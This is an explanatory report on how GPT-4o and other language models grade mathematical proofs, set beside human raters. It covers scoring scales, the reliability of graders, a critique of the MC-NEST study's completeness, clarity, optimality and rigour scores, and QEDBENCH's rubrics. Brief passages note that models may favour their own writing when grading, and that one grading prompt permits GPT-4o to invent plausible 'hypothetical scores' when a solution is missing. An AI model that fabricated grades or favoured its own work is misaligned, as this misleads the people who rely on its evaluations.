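# Grading mathematical solutions with GPT-4 and human raters: completeness, clarity, optimality, rigour, and the reliability of LLM graders

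## What is graded in a mathematical solution, and who grades it

A mathematical solution is a written argument that reaches an answer or proves a statement. Teachers, examiners and competition markers usually give marks for the argument as well as the result. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to grade solutions, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". How reliable such a grade is depends on which part of the solution it covers and what the grader can compare that part with.

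### The final answer, the worked solution and the proof

One problem shows the difference. It comes from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, published to test AI models. The task is to find every strictly increasing function g on the real numbers that takes every real value and satisfies

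g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for all x.

The final answer is g(x) = 5x. A solver can reach it in a few lines by assuming that g is linear, g(x) = ax + b. The left side then becomes a²x + ab + b and the right side becomes (a + 20)x + b, so a² = a + 20 and ab = 0. The first equation has the roots 5 and −4. Only a = 5 makes g increasing, and ab = 0 then gives b = 0. These lines are a worked solution, meaning the steps the solver wrote down to reach the answer, and their algebra is correct.

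They are not a proof, because a proof has to cover every function the problem allows, and nothing in them rules out a function whose graph is a curve. Setting x = 0, and then x = g(0), shows that g(0) = 0. For any other x, applying g repeatedly in one direction and its inverse (which exists) in the other gives a sequence in which each term equals the previous term plus 20 times the one before that. The terms must therefore have the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. If B were not 0, the second part would outweigh the first far enough backwards, and the terms there would change sign at every step. But an increasing function with g(0) = 0 never changes the sign of its input, so B is 0 and g(x) = 5x.

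OpenAI's model o3 checked only linear functions and then declared 5x the unique solution. A test that looks only at final answers would mark this solution correct, while Luong and colleagues expect that a proof competition would give it few points or none. Olympiad markers often state explicitly that a correct answer without a proof earns little or no credit. Evan Chen's guide to writing marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), reprints schemes for two "find all" problems that give 0 points for the correct answer alone.

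Checking a final answer is easier than grading the rest of a solution. It is difficult mainly because the same answer can be written in several ways. For example, "all real numbers except −4" means the same as a union of two intervals. In 2025, Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, compare final answers with the correct ones, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. The rest of this report is about grading the work that leads to the final answer.

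### Solvers, graders and what they compare with

The solver is the student or model that wrote the solution. A human rater is a person who scores it, such as a teacher, teaching assistant, competition marker or research mathematician. An LLM grader is a language model prompted or trained to score it.

Either kind of grader may use a reference solution, a rubric or a marking scheme. A reference solution is one that the organisers accept as correct and give the grader for comparison, though other solutions may also be correct. A rubric describes what each score or criterion means. A criterion is a single quality, such as clarity, that gets its own score. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn or lose points on one particular problem.

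*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Reducing the problem to a simpler case earns 1 point. Showing that two related polynomials must both lack the same power of x earns 2, deducing from this that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row earns 2, and proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and different earns the last 2. Merely stating theorems earns nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote this scheme and the others in the dataset, and human experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

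No marking scheme covers every paper. Chen advises the writers of a scheme to cover the normal papers and to leave completely different solutions and outlandish mistakes to the one person in charge of the problem. At the IMO, the leader of each national team then negotiates the marks with coordinators from the host country. According to *Contest Rules FAQs*, an unofficial page on Chen's website, the leader makes the best honest case for the team's papers, and the coordinators try to keep the marks uniform.

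### One at a time, in pairs or step by step

A grader can score a single solution on a scale (pointwise grading) or pick the better of two (pairwise grading). *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs by language models, includes a pairwise prompt, in which the model must choose the better of two proofs of the same statement.

In pairwise grading, the grader doesn't have to decide what a 5 means, but finding the best proof can take many more judgments. Finding the best of 16 proofs takes 16 pointwise gradings, or 80 if the grader scores each proof five times, while comparing every proof with every other takes 120 comparisons. A knockout bracket needs only 15, but one wrong verdict early on can eliminate the best proof. A forced choice can also make a trivial difference look like a real one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of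 answers that were deliberately close in quality. The models regularly picked winners, although their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Few of the 29 tasks were mathematical. Pairwise grading also doesn't produce the mark that a student needs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of LLM graders on student solutions, lists educational feedback among the uses that call for pointwise scores.

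*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) grades solutions step by step with five LLM graders. One checks the final answer, and each of the other four looks for a different kind of faulty step. On 80 human-labelled solutions, a single model with one prompt for everything agreed poorly with the labels, while the five graders reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. These solutions were development examples, so the score may somewhat overstate the graders' accuracy.

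### The scales

Proof competitions mostly score each problem from 0 to 7 points. Markers first decide whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. If so, they start at 7 and deduct a point or two for slips. If not, they start at 0 and seldom award more than 2. Chen explains that this is meant to make a contestant's total roughly seven times the number of problems solved. For the same reason, the points for parts of a solution often do not add up. A problem with two halves may give 2 points for either half alone and 7 for both, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7".

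| Points | Meaning at the USAMO, from *Contest Rules FAQs* | Rating in Luong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Solved | Correct |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could repair | Almost |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake away from the central idea | – |
| 3–4 | Rare; two-part problems and odd cases | – |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress | – |
| 1 | Significant progress | Partial |
| 0 | Special cases, or much writing without progress | Incorrect |

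The right-hand column is simplified for machines. Luong and colleagues let their human experts give any whole number from 0 to 7, but their LLM grader may give only 7, 6, 1 or 0. Because of this restriction, a model that put every proof in the right category would still have an average error of 3.9% on their set of 1,000 graded proofs.

Other scales appear later in this report, the coarsest being pass or fail. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of LLM graders on university-level proofs, uses tiers between 0 and 1, so a nearly perfect proof gets 0.9. A grader can also score each criterion separately from 0 to 100, so a solution might get 95 for completeness and 60 for clarity. The olympiad scale has no separate score for clarity. A correct and complete solution gets 7 however ugly it is, although *Contest Rules FAQs* warns that graders give no points for what they cannot understand.

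Scores with the same label do not convert neatly between different scales. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at how researchers had used LLMs to score the fluency of text summaries. The human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5, while the LLM studies used 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and some also changed the definition of fluency.

### What happens when a language model grades

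First, a program assembles the prompt, a single long text. In the proof grader of Luong and colleagues, the prompt begins with an instruction to act as a strict IMO grader and an explanation of the four permitted scores. It then gives the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for that problem and, last, the solution to grade. Where the guidelines conflict with the general explanation, the guidelines take precedence. Other set-ups supply much less, sometimes only the problem and the solution to grade.

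The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It works through the argument, notes the flaws and writes a score between two fixed markers. An ordinary program finds the markers and copies the number. The prompt that Ma and colleagues use also requires a written justification of the points and a list of specific errors, which a teacher or student could read.

Running the same prompt twice can produce different grades, mainly because of randomness that is built in deliberately. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

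Some variation remains, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced to rounding in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 first and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order depends on factors such as the type and number of processors and how many requests they handle together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference of that size can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then change too.

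Yuan and colleagues measured this on models that were solving problems. For grading, Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times over the same competition proofs in 2025. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.98 points out of 7, and that average varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A stable average can still hide large changes in the scores of individual proofs. Taking the median of the five scores for each proof reduced the average difference to 0.93.

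### What the grades are for, and why experts cannot give them all

Developers and researchers use grades to compare models, and teachers use them for coursework. Developers also use them in training, where a model writes many solutions and they choose which ones it learns from based on the grades. Ma and colleagues tested how well graders could make that choice by having o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and letting different graders pick the best. Human experts would have picked proofs worth 4.62 points out of 7 on average. An o3 grader with a 0–7 scale picked proofs worth 4.14, and one that could only pass or fail a proof picked proofs worth 2.48. The 0–7 grader also had a marking scheme and took the median of five runs, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

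Experts could in principle do all of this grading, and for small datasets they do. Five people with experience of national olympiads or of the Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, graded the 435 solutions in the main dataset of Ma and colleagues. Two of them first graded 108 solutions each to align their standards. After that, more than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and the experts discussed their disagreements. But each new model that researchers want to compare produces another set of proofs to grade. A course with 200 students and five problems a week produces 1,000 solutions a week, and training a model requires a grade for each of its attempts.

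A computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, so graders don't have to judge whether it is correct, but students and most mathematicians write in ordinary language. Luong and colleagues built an LLM grader to rely less on experts, but they still used human grades for their main results on proofs and advise others to keep a human check on individual grades.

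### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if the same solution gets the same grade every time. It is valid if its grades measure the quality they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error.

A program that gives 7 points to any solution of the problem above that ends in g(x) = 5x would be perfectly reliable. Its scores would be a valid measure of whether the final answer is correct, but useless as a measure of rigour, because the straight-line solution and the full proof would both get 7.

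In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM graders change their verdicts when they should. They made small edits to scientific claims, some changing only the wording and others making the claim go further than its evidence. Seven LLM graders kept their verdict after about 94% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that overstated the evidence. The test contained no mathematics, but a flawed proof can also differ from a sound one by a few words.

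*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested how well DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, marked structured physics questions at several temperatures. Its average error was about 0.11 of the full mark when it had a correct solution to consult, and about 0.36 when it had a false one. Changing the temperature moved neither figure by more than about 0.01, so repeating the marking would not have revealed that the false solution had roughly tripled the error.

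Repeated runs can test only reliability. To test validity, researchers mostly compare an LLM's grades with those of human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this assumes the human grades are sound. In the fields they reviewed, raters often worked from vague instructions and undefined criteria.

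## The GPT-4o study that scored completeness, clarity, optimality and rigour

The olympiad scale gives a solution a single mark. Rabby, Keya and Auer (2024), in the preprint *MC-NEST*, wanted to know more about their system's solutions, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 100 for completeness, clarity, optimality and rigour. They posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in 2025. Most of it describes a method for getting language models to solve hard problems, and the four scores are a supplementary check.

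### The solver and the problems

The method, also called MC-NEST, makes a language model improve its own answers. A program keeps a tree of candidate solutions. In each round, or rollout, it picks a candidate, favouring those with high scores and those it has seldom tried. The model criticises that candidate, writes a new version and scores it between −100 and 100. The program passes the score back up the tree, where it influences the next pick. In the paper's worked example, a list of positive integers contains 68 and averages 56. Removing 68 lowers the average to 55, and the task is to find the largest number the list could contain. The model starts from "I don't know" and proposes 125, 200, 232 and finally 649, which is correct.

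Rabby and colleagues ran the solver on 300 problems, each with at least one human-written solution. Half were from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and working earns no credit. The other half were from MathOdyssey, a dataset for testing language models. They tested GPT-4o, Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini, and Mistral 7B as the solver. Mistral 7B solved none of the problems with this method and has no quality scores.

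### The four criteria and the grading prompt

The problem about the list shows what each criterion covers. If the list has n numbers, then 56n − 68 = 55(n − 1), so n = 13. The 12 numbers other than 68 add up to 660. The largest that any of them can be is 660 − 11 = 649, when the other 11 are all 1.

- **Completeness** means that all the necessary steps are there and connect logically. A solution that jumped from the equation to 649 would lose points.
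- **Clarity** means that the explanation and notation are unambiguous and easy to follow. Here a writer should explain what n stands for.
- **Optimality** means efficiency, to which the grading prompt adds elegance. Trying one list after another might also lead to 649, but much more slowly.
- **Mathematical rigour** means that the solver states all assumptions, justifications and definitions explicitly and appropriately. The 11 ones need a justification, which is that the numbers are positive integers and may repeat.

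These definitions overlap. If a solver never explains why the other numbers can all be 1, a grader could treat that as a missing step, a missing justification or both.

The grading prompt gives GPT-4o the role of an assistant that specialises in complex mathematics and scores solutions objectively. It then introduces two solutions, labelled "Human Solution" and "MC-NEST Solution", lists the four criteria at 100 points each, and includes an instruction to compare them. The two solutions follow, the human one first. But the reply template has room for only four scores, all for the MC-NEST solution. Rabby and colleagues used the December 2024 version of GPT-4o, ran the check "multiple times" and averaged the results, but they don't give the number of runs.

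As printed, the prompt has no place for the problem, so GPT-4o has to infer it from the human solution. The prompt doesn't explain what a 60 or a 90 means. It also discourages any text beyond the requested output, which leaves GPT-4o little room to work through the argument before choosing its scores.

The missing scores for the human solutions matter more, because without them a reader can't tell whether 84 is high or low. If GPT-4o had given the human solutions 98, the solver's 84 would point to a real difference in quality, whereas 83 would mean the solver was doing as well as people. Scoring both solutions would have required only four more numbers in each reply.

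The solver's instructions also don't match the criteria. When the solver revises a candidate, its prompt specifies a "direct and concise solution", with one field for the thought process and another for a number. GPT-4o then scores the result partly on whether it includes every step. A low completeness score could therefore result from the solver following its instructions.

### The scores

The table sets GPT-4o's quality scores beside the share of problems that each solver got right with MC-NEST.

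| Solver | Problems | Solved | Completeness | Clarity | Optimality | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIME | 38.6% | 87.24 | 81.20 | 79.48 | 81.29 |
| GPT-4o | MathOdyssey | 13.3% | 89.28 | 86.42 | 80.35 | 86.78 |
| Phi-3-mini | AIME | 7.33% | 88.33 | 82.91 | 77.50 | 82.91 |
| Phi-3-mini | MathOdyssey | 2.0% | 83.75 | 82.50 | 78.75 | 80.00 |

The overall average scores are 84.00 for GPT-4o and 82.08 for Phi-3-mini. GPT-4o solved about five times as many AIME problems, yet Phi-3-mini's AIME solutions scored slightly higher on three of the four criteria. Rabby and colleagues conclude that if a model can solve a problem with their method, its solution will be about as good as another model's.

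That conclusion makes sense only if GPT-4o scored just the solved problems. The paper doesn't state this, but the averages strongly suggest it. If GPT-4o scored in multiples of 5, as people and language models often do on a 100-point scale, the average of four scores would be a multiple of 1.25. All four of Phi-3-mini's MathOdyssey averages are multiples of 1.25. A single run of such scores over all 150 problems could not average 83.75.

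All 16 averages in the table fit this pattern. Phi-3-mini's AIME averages are consistent with 12 solutions, and GPT-4o's are consistent with 58 solutions on AIME and 14 on MathOdyssey. For example, GPT-4o's clarity score on AIME would be 4,710 points divided by 58, or 81.207, which the paper truncates to 81.20.

These counts also appear elsewhere in the paper as numbers of solved problems. GPT-4o solved 58 AIME problems in its best configuration, and Phi-3-mini solved 12 AIME and 4 MathOdyssey problems in its best ones. GPT-4o solved 14 MathOdyssey problems with 16 rollouts, although it managed 20 with 24 rollouts. (The paper is not quite consistent here. The percentages for Phi-3-mini in the table above correspond to 11 and 3 problems, one fewer each time.)

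If this reading is right, the quality check covers 88 solutions, and Phi-3-mini's MathOdyssey row covers only four. Five extra points for one of those four would raise an average in that row by 1.25 points. The overall averages also give each dataset equal weight, so GPT-4o's 14 MathOdyssey solutions count as much as its 58 AIME solutions. Weighting every solution equally gives averages of 82.97 for GPT-4o and 82.50 for Phi-3-mini, and reduces the gap from 1.92 points to 0.47.

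Even that comparison covers different problems for each model, because the two models solved different numbers of them. Phi-3-mini's few successes were probably on easier problems, where a complete and clear solution is easier to write. A fairer test would compare the models only on problems that both solved.

Averaging several runs with different scores would normally produce finer fractions than these, which suggests that either GPT-4o's totals were the same every time or the table shows a single run.

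### What the humans did

Rabby and colleagues call their procedure a "Human-LLM Based Quality Check", and the caption of their results table includes the phrase "Human and GPT-4 Evaluation". People contributed in two ways. They supplied and verified the reference solutions, and they cross-checked the models' responses for correctness when the researchers were choosing the number of rollouts.

The quality scores are best read as GPT-4o's ratings of solutions whose answers people had checked. The table has one number for each criterion, and the description of the scoring mentions only GPT-4o. The paper reports no separate human scores for clarity or rigour, and no statistic for agreement between a human rater and GPT-4o.

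Rabby and colleagues support their use of GPT-4o as a grader by citing earlier work that found GPT-4 reliable as an evaluator. They also gave GPT-4o a human solution to compare with and planned repeated runs to even out its scores. The paper's main result, the number of problems solved, doesn't depend on the quality scores. Still, agreement with people on other tasks is weak evidence that GPT-4o can score mathematical rigour reliably. Human grading was also feasible, since the experts in the study by Ma and colleagues graded about five times as many solutions as this check seems to have covered.

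### What the scores leave open

None of the four criteria measures whether the solution is correct. Suppose a solution to the list problem includes every step, uses clear notation and a short method, and states its assumptions, but subtracts 10 instead of 11 at the end and gives the answer 650. A grader might take points off under rigour or completeness, but the definitions don't require this.

This probably did little harm in the study if GPT-4o scored only solutions with correct answers, but it would matter to anyone who reused the prompt on unchecked work. Adding a separate score for correctness, or capping the other scores when the argument fails, would fix the problem.

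Scoring only solved problems also removes most of the bad solutions, so these averages can't show whether GPT-4o gives flawed arguments lower scores than sound ones, as a useful grader must. Some of the 88 solutions may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, just as one solver found g(x) = 5x after considering only linear functions. The paper doesn't identify any such cases or report how GPT-4o scored them. A simple test would be to delete a necessary step from some of the human solutions and see whether the completeness and rigour scores fall.

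GPT-4o also graded its own solutions in two of the four rows, which may have biased the scores because models can favour their own writing (self-preference). It could also see from the labels which solution came from a person and which from a machine. The results show no clear sign of favouritism. GPT-4o scored its own solutions higher on MathOdyssey, but gave Phi-3-mini a slightly higher average on AIME. With so few solutions, and different problems for each model, a bias of several points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

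The solver's search depends on the scores GPT-4o gives its own answers, so it provides some indirect evidence of how well the model judges its own work. In the worked example, GPT-4o scored the wrong answers 125, 200 and 232 at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, although it was instructed to apply "very strict standards". It ranked the correct answer highest, at 90, but its scores for the wrong answers were far too generous.

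More rounds of search also failed to help. The configuration that solved 58 AIME problems with 4 rollouts solved 37 with 8 and 31 with 36. On MathOdyssey, the search solved at most 20 problems, while asking GPT-4o to think step by step solved 25. If the model's scores had reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, extra candidates should have improved the results, or at least not made them much worse. Poor self-scoring may not be the only cause, since Rabby and colleagues attribute the weak MathOdyssey results to problems that need intuition more than step-by-step refinement. GPT-4o was also given a human solution in the quality check, but not in the search.

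The last line of the grading prompt is the easiest to fix. It includes the instruction "Use hypothetical scores and comparisons if specific solutions are not provided." If a program failed to paste in a solution, this instruction would allow GPT-4o to invent four scores that look just like real ones. There is no evidence that this happened in the study, but a grading prompt should ask for an error message when a solution is missing.

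### Other ways to divide up the quality of a solution

Researchers had already scored mathematical answers on more than correctness. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder and colleagues (2023) had human raters with mathematical training give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and add codes for particular faults, such as a wrong computation or a missing proof step. A fault code covers less than a score for rigour, but it is easier to check because a second rater can look for the specific fault.

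*Evaluation of LLMs for mathematical problem solving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on correctness. It assesses GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on five dimensions: whether the final answer is correct, the steps are complete, each step is valid, the intermediate calculations are accurate, and the model understood the problem. The problems range from school arithmetic to 130 questions from courses at the University of New South Wales.

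This scheme deals much better with the solver who answers 650. The steps would still count as complete, but the solution would fail on calculation and final answer, and a student would know what to correct. The scheme also helped distinguish the models. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 tended to leave out intermediate steps, while GPT-4o sometimes explained too little or lacked precision. But none of the five dimensions measures how efficient or elegant a method is, so two correct solutions could get the same scores even if one was ten times as long.

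In a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez Orozco, Cruz Soto and Peñaloza Pérez describe a scheme closer to the one in *MC-NEST*. Their five criteria are reasoning and justification, clarity and coherence, creativity and procedure, mathematical notation, and complete development. Each is scored from 1 to 4, with a written description of every level, which GPT-4o did not have.

Criteria can overlap even when they have written descriptions. To get a 4 for complete development, a solution must include every step and have no calculation errors, so that criterion measures both completeness and correctness. For creativity and procedure, a 4 requires an original or ingenious approach, while a correct standard method gets a 3. A teacher who only wants to know whether a student has learned the standard method should probably drop the creativity criterion.

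Lopez Orozco and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, grade 105 answers by six language models, including Grok-4, released in July 2025. They then used a statistical method to map the ratings, placing those that tend to occur together near each other. Along the main axis, the top ratings for reasoning, clarity and complete development fell between −0.65 and −0.78, while the bottom ratings for reasoning, clarity and creativity fell between 1.88 and 1.96. Answers that did badly on one criterion therefore tended to do badly on others.

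The scores may rise and fall together because a solver who doesn't understand a problem will usually explain it badly too. There could also be a halo effect, in which the grader's overall impression of an answer influences every score. GPT-4-Turbo's scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Lopez Orozco and colleagues ask whether clarity and complete development might be a single dimension, and they recommend factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out how many distinct qualities a set of scores measures.

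The same question applies to GPT-4o's scores for clarity and rigour in *MC-NEST*. Phi-3-mini's AIME solutions averaged 82.91 on both. The averages for GPT-4o's own AIME solutions correspond to totals of 4,710 and 4,715 points over 58 solutions. GPT-4o may have given nearly every solution the same score on both criteria, or large differences in both directions may have cancelled out. Telling which happened would require the scores for individual solutions.

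## Completeness and rigour: when a step is missing or unjustified

*MC-NEST* defines completeness and rigour in overlapping ways, but sharper definitions separate them. A solution is complete if it states every claim the argument needs and covers every case the problem allows. It is rigorous if every claim it states follows from earlier claims or permitted assumptions, for a reason that the solution gives or that its intended reader can supply. A grader therefore has to work out which claims and cases a solution needs in order to judge its completeness, but can judge its rigour by checking the claims it states.

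### One proof with one step changed

The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (not a fraction of two whole numbers) shows how far the criteria differ.

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are positive whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even.
3. Therefore p is even, because an odd number 2m + 1 has the square 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, which is odd.
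4. Write p = 2k. Then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k², and q is even for the same reason.
5. So 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts line 1.

Suppose three solvers hand in this proof with line 3 changed. The first omits it and goes straight from "p² is even" to "write p = 2k". The second writes only "therefore p is even". The third writes that p is even because any number that divides p² also divides p.

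That last reason is false, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. It would also "prove" that √4 = 2 is irrational. From p² = 4q², the solver would conclude that 4 divides p, then that 4 divides q, and reach the same contradiction.

The scores below, out of 10, are one reasonable way to mark the three versions for two kinds of reader.

| Line 3 | First-year course: completeness | First-year course: rigour | Research journal: completeness | Research journal: rigour |
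|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asserted without a reason | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Given a false reason | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

These scores count each fault once. A stricter marker could also take rigour points off the version with the missing line, because "write p = 2k" makes no sense unless p is even. But that version would then score lower than the bare assertion, even though both leave the reader the same work to do. *PACE* (2026), which describes an AI system for research proofs, similarly rules out further deductions for a gap that has already lowered a claim's grade.

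Counting each fault once lets a solver raise the rigour score by deleting a doubtful line. Even a blank page would get 10 for rigour, because it makes no unjustified claims. A rigour score therefore means little without the completeness score.

The difference between completeness and rigour is clearest when a proof omits a whole case. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into a formal language. In one proof, about two lines that cross inside a circle, Euclid treats the case where both lines pass through the centre and the case where neither does, but not the case where only one does. A grader who checks only the written steps could find nothing wrong. The translators marked 17 gaps in Euclid's reasoning in Book III alone, though they add that what counts as a gap is subjective.

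Many graders don't separate completeness from rigour. The grading prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) lists omitted cases, missing base cases in an induction and unjustified appeals to symmetry together as "critical rigor gaps". This does little harm when a solution gets a single overall mark. The difference between a gap and an error usually matters more. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes how the philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes steps that an author worked through but chose to omit, steps that the author never checked, and inferences that fail. Failed inferences, such as the false reason above, are always mistakes.

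When a step is missing or stated without justification, a reader can't tell from the page whether the writer deliberately left out the details or never checked them. Readers of a research paper usually assume the author checked. A teacher has less reason to assume this of a student, because the exercise is often meant to test whether the student can fill the gap.

### Which gaps count depends on the reader

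Every written proof leaves something out, so a grader needs a rule for which omissions matter. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tells the grader to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. The proof about √2 depends on line 3, but anyone who has worked with odd and even numbers can supply the reason, so the bare assertion would pass. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, uses a stricter prompt. Intermediate claims earn credit only if the proof justifies them, and a plausible step with too little justification earns partial credit.

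Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, describe an AI teaching assistant that they tested on first-year exercises from Imperial College London. Their marking scale runs from 0 to 5. A solution can get 5 even if it uses trivial results without thorough justification. Omitting small logical steps means a 4, insufficient justification a 3, and using non-trivial properties without proof a 2. The bare assertion "p² is even, so p is even" could therefore get anywhere from 2 to 5, depending mostly on whether the grader considers it trivial. Teachers can guide such decisions by specifying in the system what students may use and how much detail they should give.

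Philosophers of mathematics have made the same point about research. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) argues that a proof is acceptable to an audience that regards each kind of step in it as rigorous. A step that specialists accept may need to be broken into smaller steps for other mathematicians, and into still smaller ones for students.

Authors can misjudge how much detail their readers need. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) reports that the 19th-century mathematician Évariste Galois wrote so briefly that his readers thought the mathematics itself was underdeveloped. Too many details can also make an argument less reliable, according to *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), which explores the idea that rigour is whatever lets the relevant audience see how an argument supports its conclusion.

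On that view even a fallacious argument can be rigorous, so the view is a poor basis for marking. A solver who gives a false reason would get credit for showing the reader exactly what the argument rests on. Showing this helps a teacher see what to correct, but it should be marked under clarity.

### QEDBENCH's six tiers and two rubrics

*QEDBENCH* is the clearest attempt to build these distinctions into a grading scale. Its 48 human experts used six tiers to grade AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems.

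| Score | Tier | Typical solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Perfect | Has no errors and proves everything that isn't common knowledge |
| 0.9 | Minor oversight | Reasons correctly, but misses a small edge case or explains a finer point too little |
| 0.75 | Small error | Contains one miscalculation or wrong assumption that doesn't spread |
| 0.5 | Cumulative errors | Contains several small mistakes, or a medium one that affects later steps |
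| 0.25 | Structural failure | Goes wrong early on, or shows little understanding |
| 0 | Incorrect | Is wrong throughout, proves something else or relies on invented facts |

The difference between 0.9 and 0.75 is whether the proof fails to explain a fact or gets something wrong. A proof needs at least 0.9 to pass. The bare assertion about √2 would get 0.9, or 1.0 if the grader considers the step common knowledge. The false reason fits 0.75 because it is a wrong assumption that happens to lead to a true conclusion, so it introduces no errors into later lines.

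Each problem has two rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and human experts revised them to match their own standards. The expert rubric allows implicit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric is for undergraduate coursework and requires explicit derivations from the definitions in the course. The human experts graded with the expert rubric only, while the LLM graders used both.

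One problem concerns a graph, meaning a set of n points with links between some of them. For some positive constant α, any n/2 points together have at least n/2 + αn neighbours. The task is to prove that, given k sets that each contain at least (1 − α)n of the points, a path can visit one point from each set in order.

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, any 50 points have at least 60 neighbours, and each set contains at least 90 points. The proof tracks which points in each set a path can reach. If there are at least 50 of them, at least 60 + 90 − 100 = 50 of their neighbours lie in the next set. The path can therefore always continue, and tracing it backwards from the last set gives the points to visit.

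This argument has a gap that is easy to miss. The condition covers sets of exactly 50 points, but a path might be able to reach 70. Choosing any 50 of the 70 fixes this, since all their neighbours are also neighbours of the larger set. A solution that skips this step and applies the condition directly to the 70 points gets 0.9 under the expert rubric if the solver clearly had the step in mind, but 0.75 if the solver seems to believe that the condition covers larger sets. The course-specific rubric makes nearly the same distinction. The conclusion is true in both cases, and the grader has to infer from the rest of the solution whether the solver skipped a reason or relied on a false one.

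The two rubrics score another omission differently. The proof needs the first set to contain at least n/2 points, so α must be at most 1/2. This follows from the condition, because n/2 points can't have more than n neighbours. A solution that uses this fact without stating it fits the description of 0.9 in the expert rubric and of 0.75 in the course-specific one, so it could pass under one rubric and fail under the other.

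The course-specific rubric also contains a small error. It requires α to be strictly less than 1/2 and gives α ≥ 1/2 as an example of a contradictory assumption. But if four points are all linked to one another, any two of them have all four as neighbours, which satisfies the condition with α exactly 1/2. A grader who followed the rubric strictly could penalise a student for correctly allowing α = 1/2.

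### Citing a theorem that makes the exercise trivial

A student can also avoid line 3. By the rational root theorem, a fraction in lowest terms can solve x² − 2 = 0 only if its numerator divides 2 and its denominator is 1. That leaves ±1 and ±2, and none of their squares is 2, so √2 is irrational. This solution is complete and rigorous, but it doesn't show that the student can construct the usual argument.

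A more extreme version proves that the cube root of 2 is irrational. If it were p/q for positive integers p and q, then p³ = q³ + q³, which contradicts Fermat's Last Theorem. The deduction is valid, but it relies on a theorem that took mathematicians more than 300 years to prove, although the exercise can be solved directly in a few lines.

Neither completeness nor rigour covers a solution whose fault is that it starts from too advanced a result. *QEDBENCH* addresses this in its instructions to the grader. In course mode, the grader must penalise advanced machinery that the solver doesn't derive, while expert mode allows standard graduate-level theorems. Even the expert rubric for the graph problem gives only 0.25 to a solution that relies entirely on an advanced result without checking its conditions.

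Although the human experts used the expert rubric, they often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a solver used an advanced theorem to skip the core of the argument. The LLM graders mostly failed to apply such penalties, even when instructed to. If a teacher wants students to avoid certain theorems, it is fairest to say so in the exercise.

### The claim that a checked proof needs no judge

A formal proof leaves much less to the reader's judgment. In Lean, completeness and rigour become a single pass-or-fail test, because a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. All three altered versions of the √2 proof would fail if translated literally. Lean rejects "write p = 2k" without a proof that p is even. The bare assertion needs either a proof or a result from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and nobody can prove the false reason.

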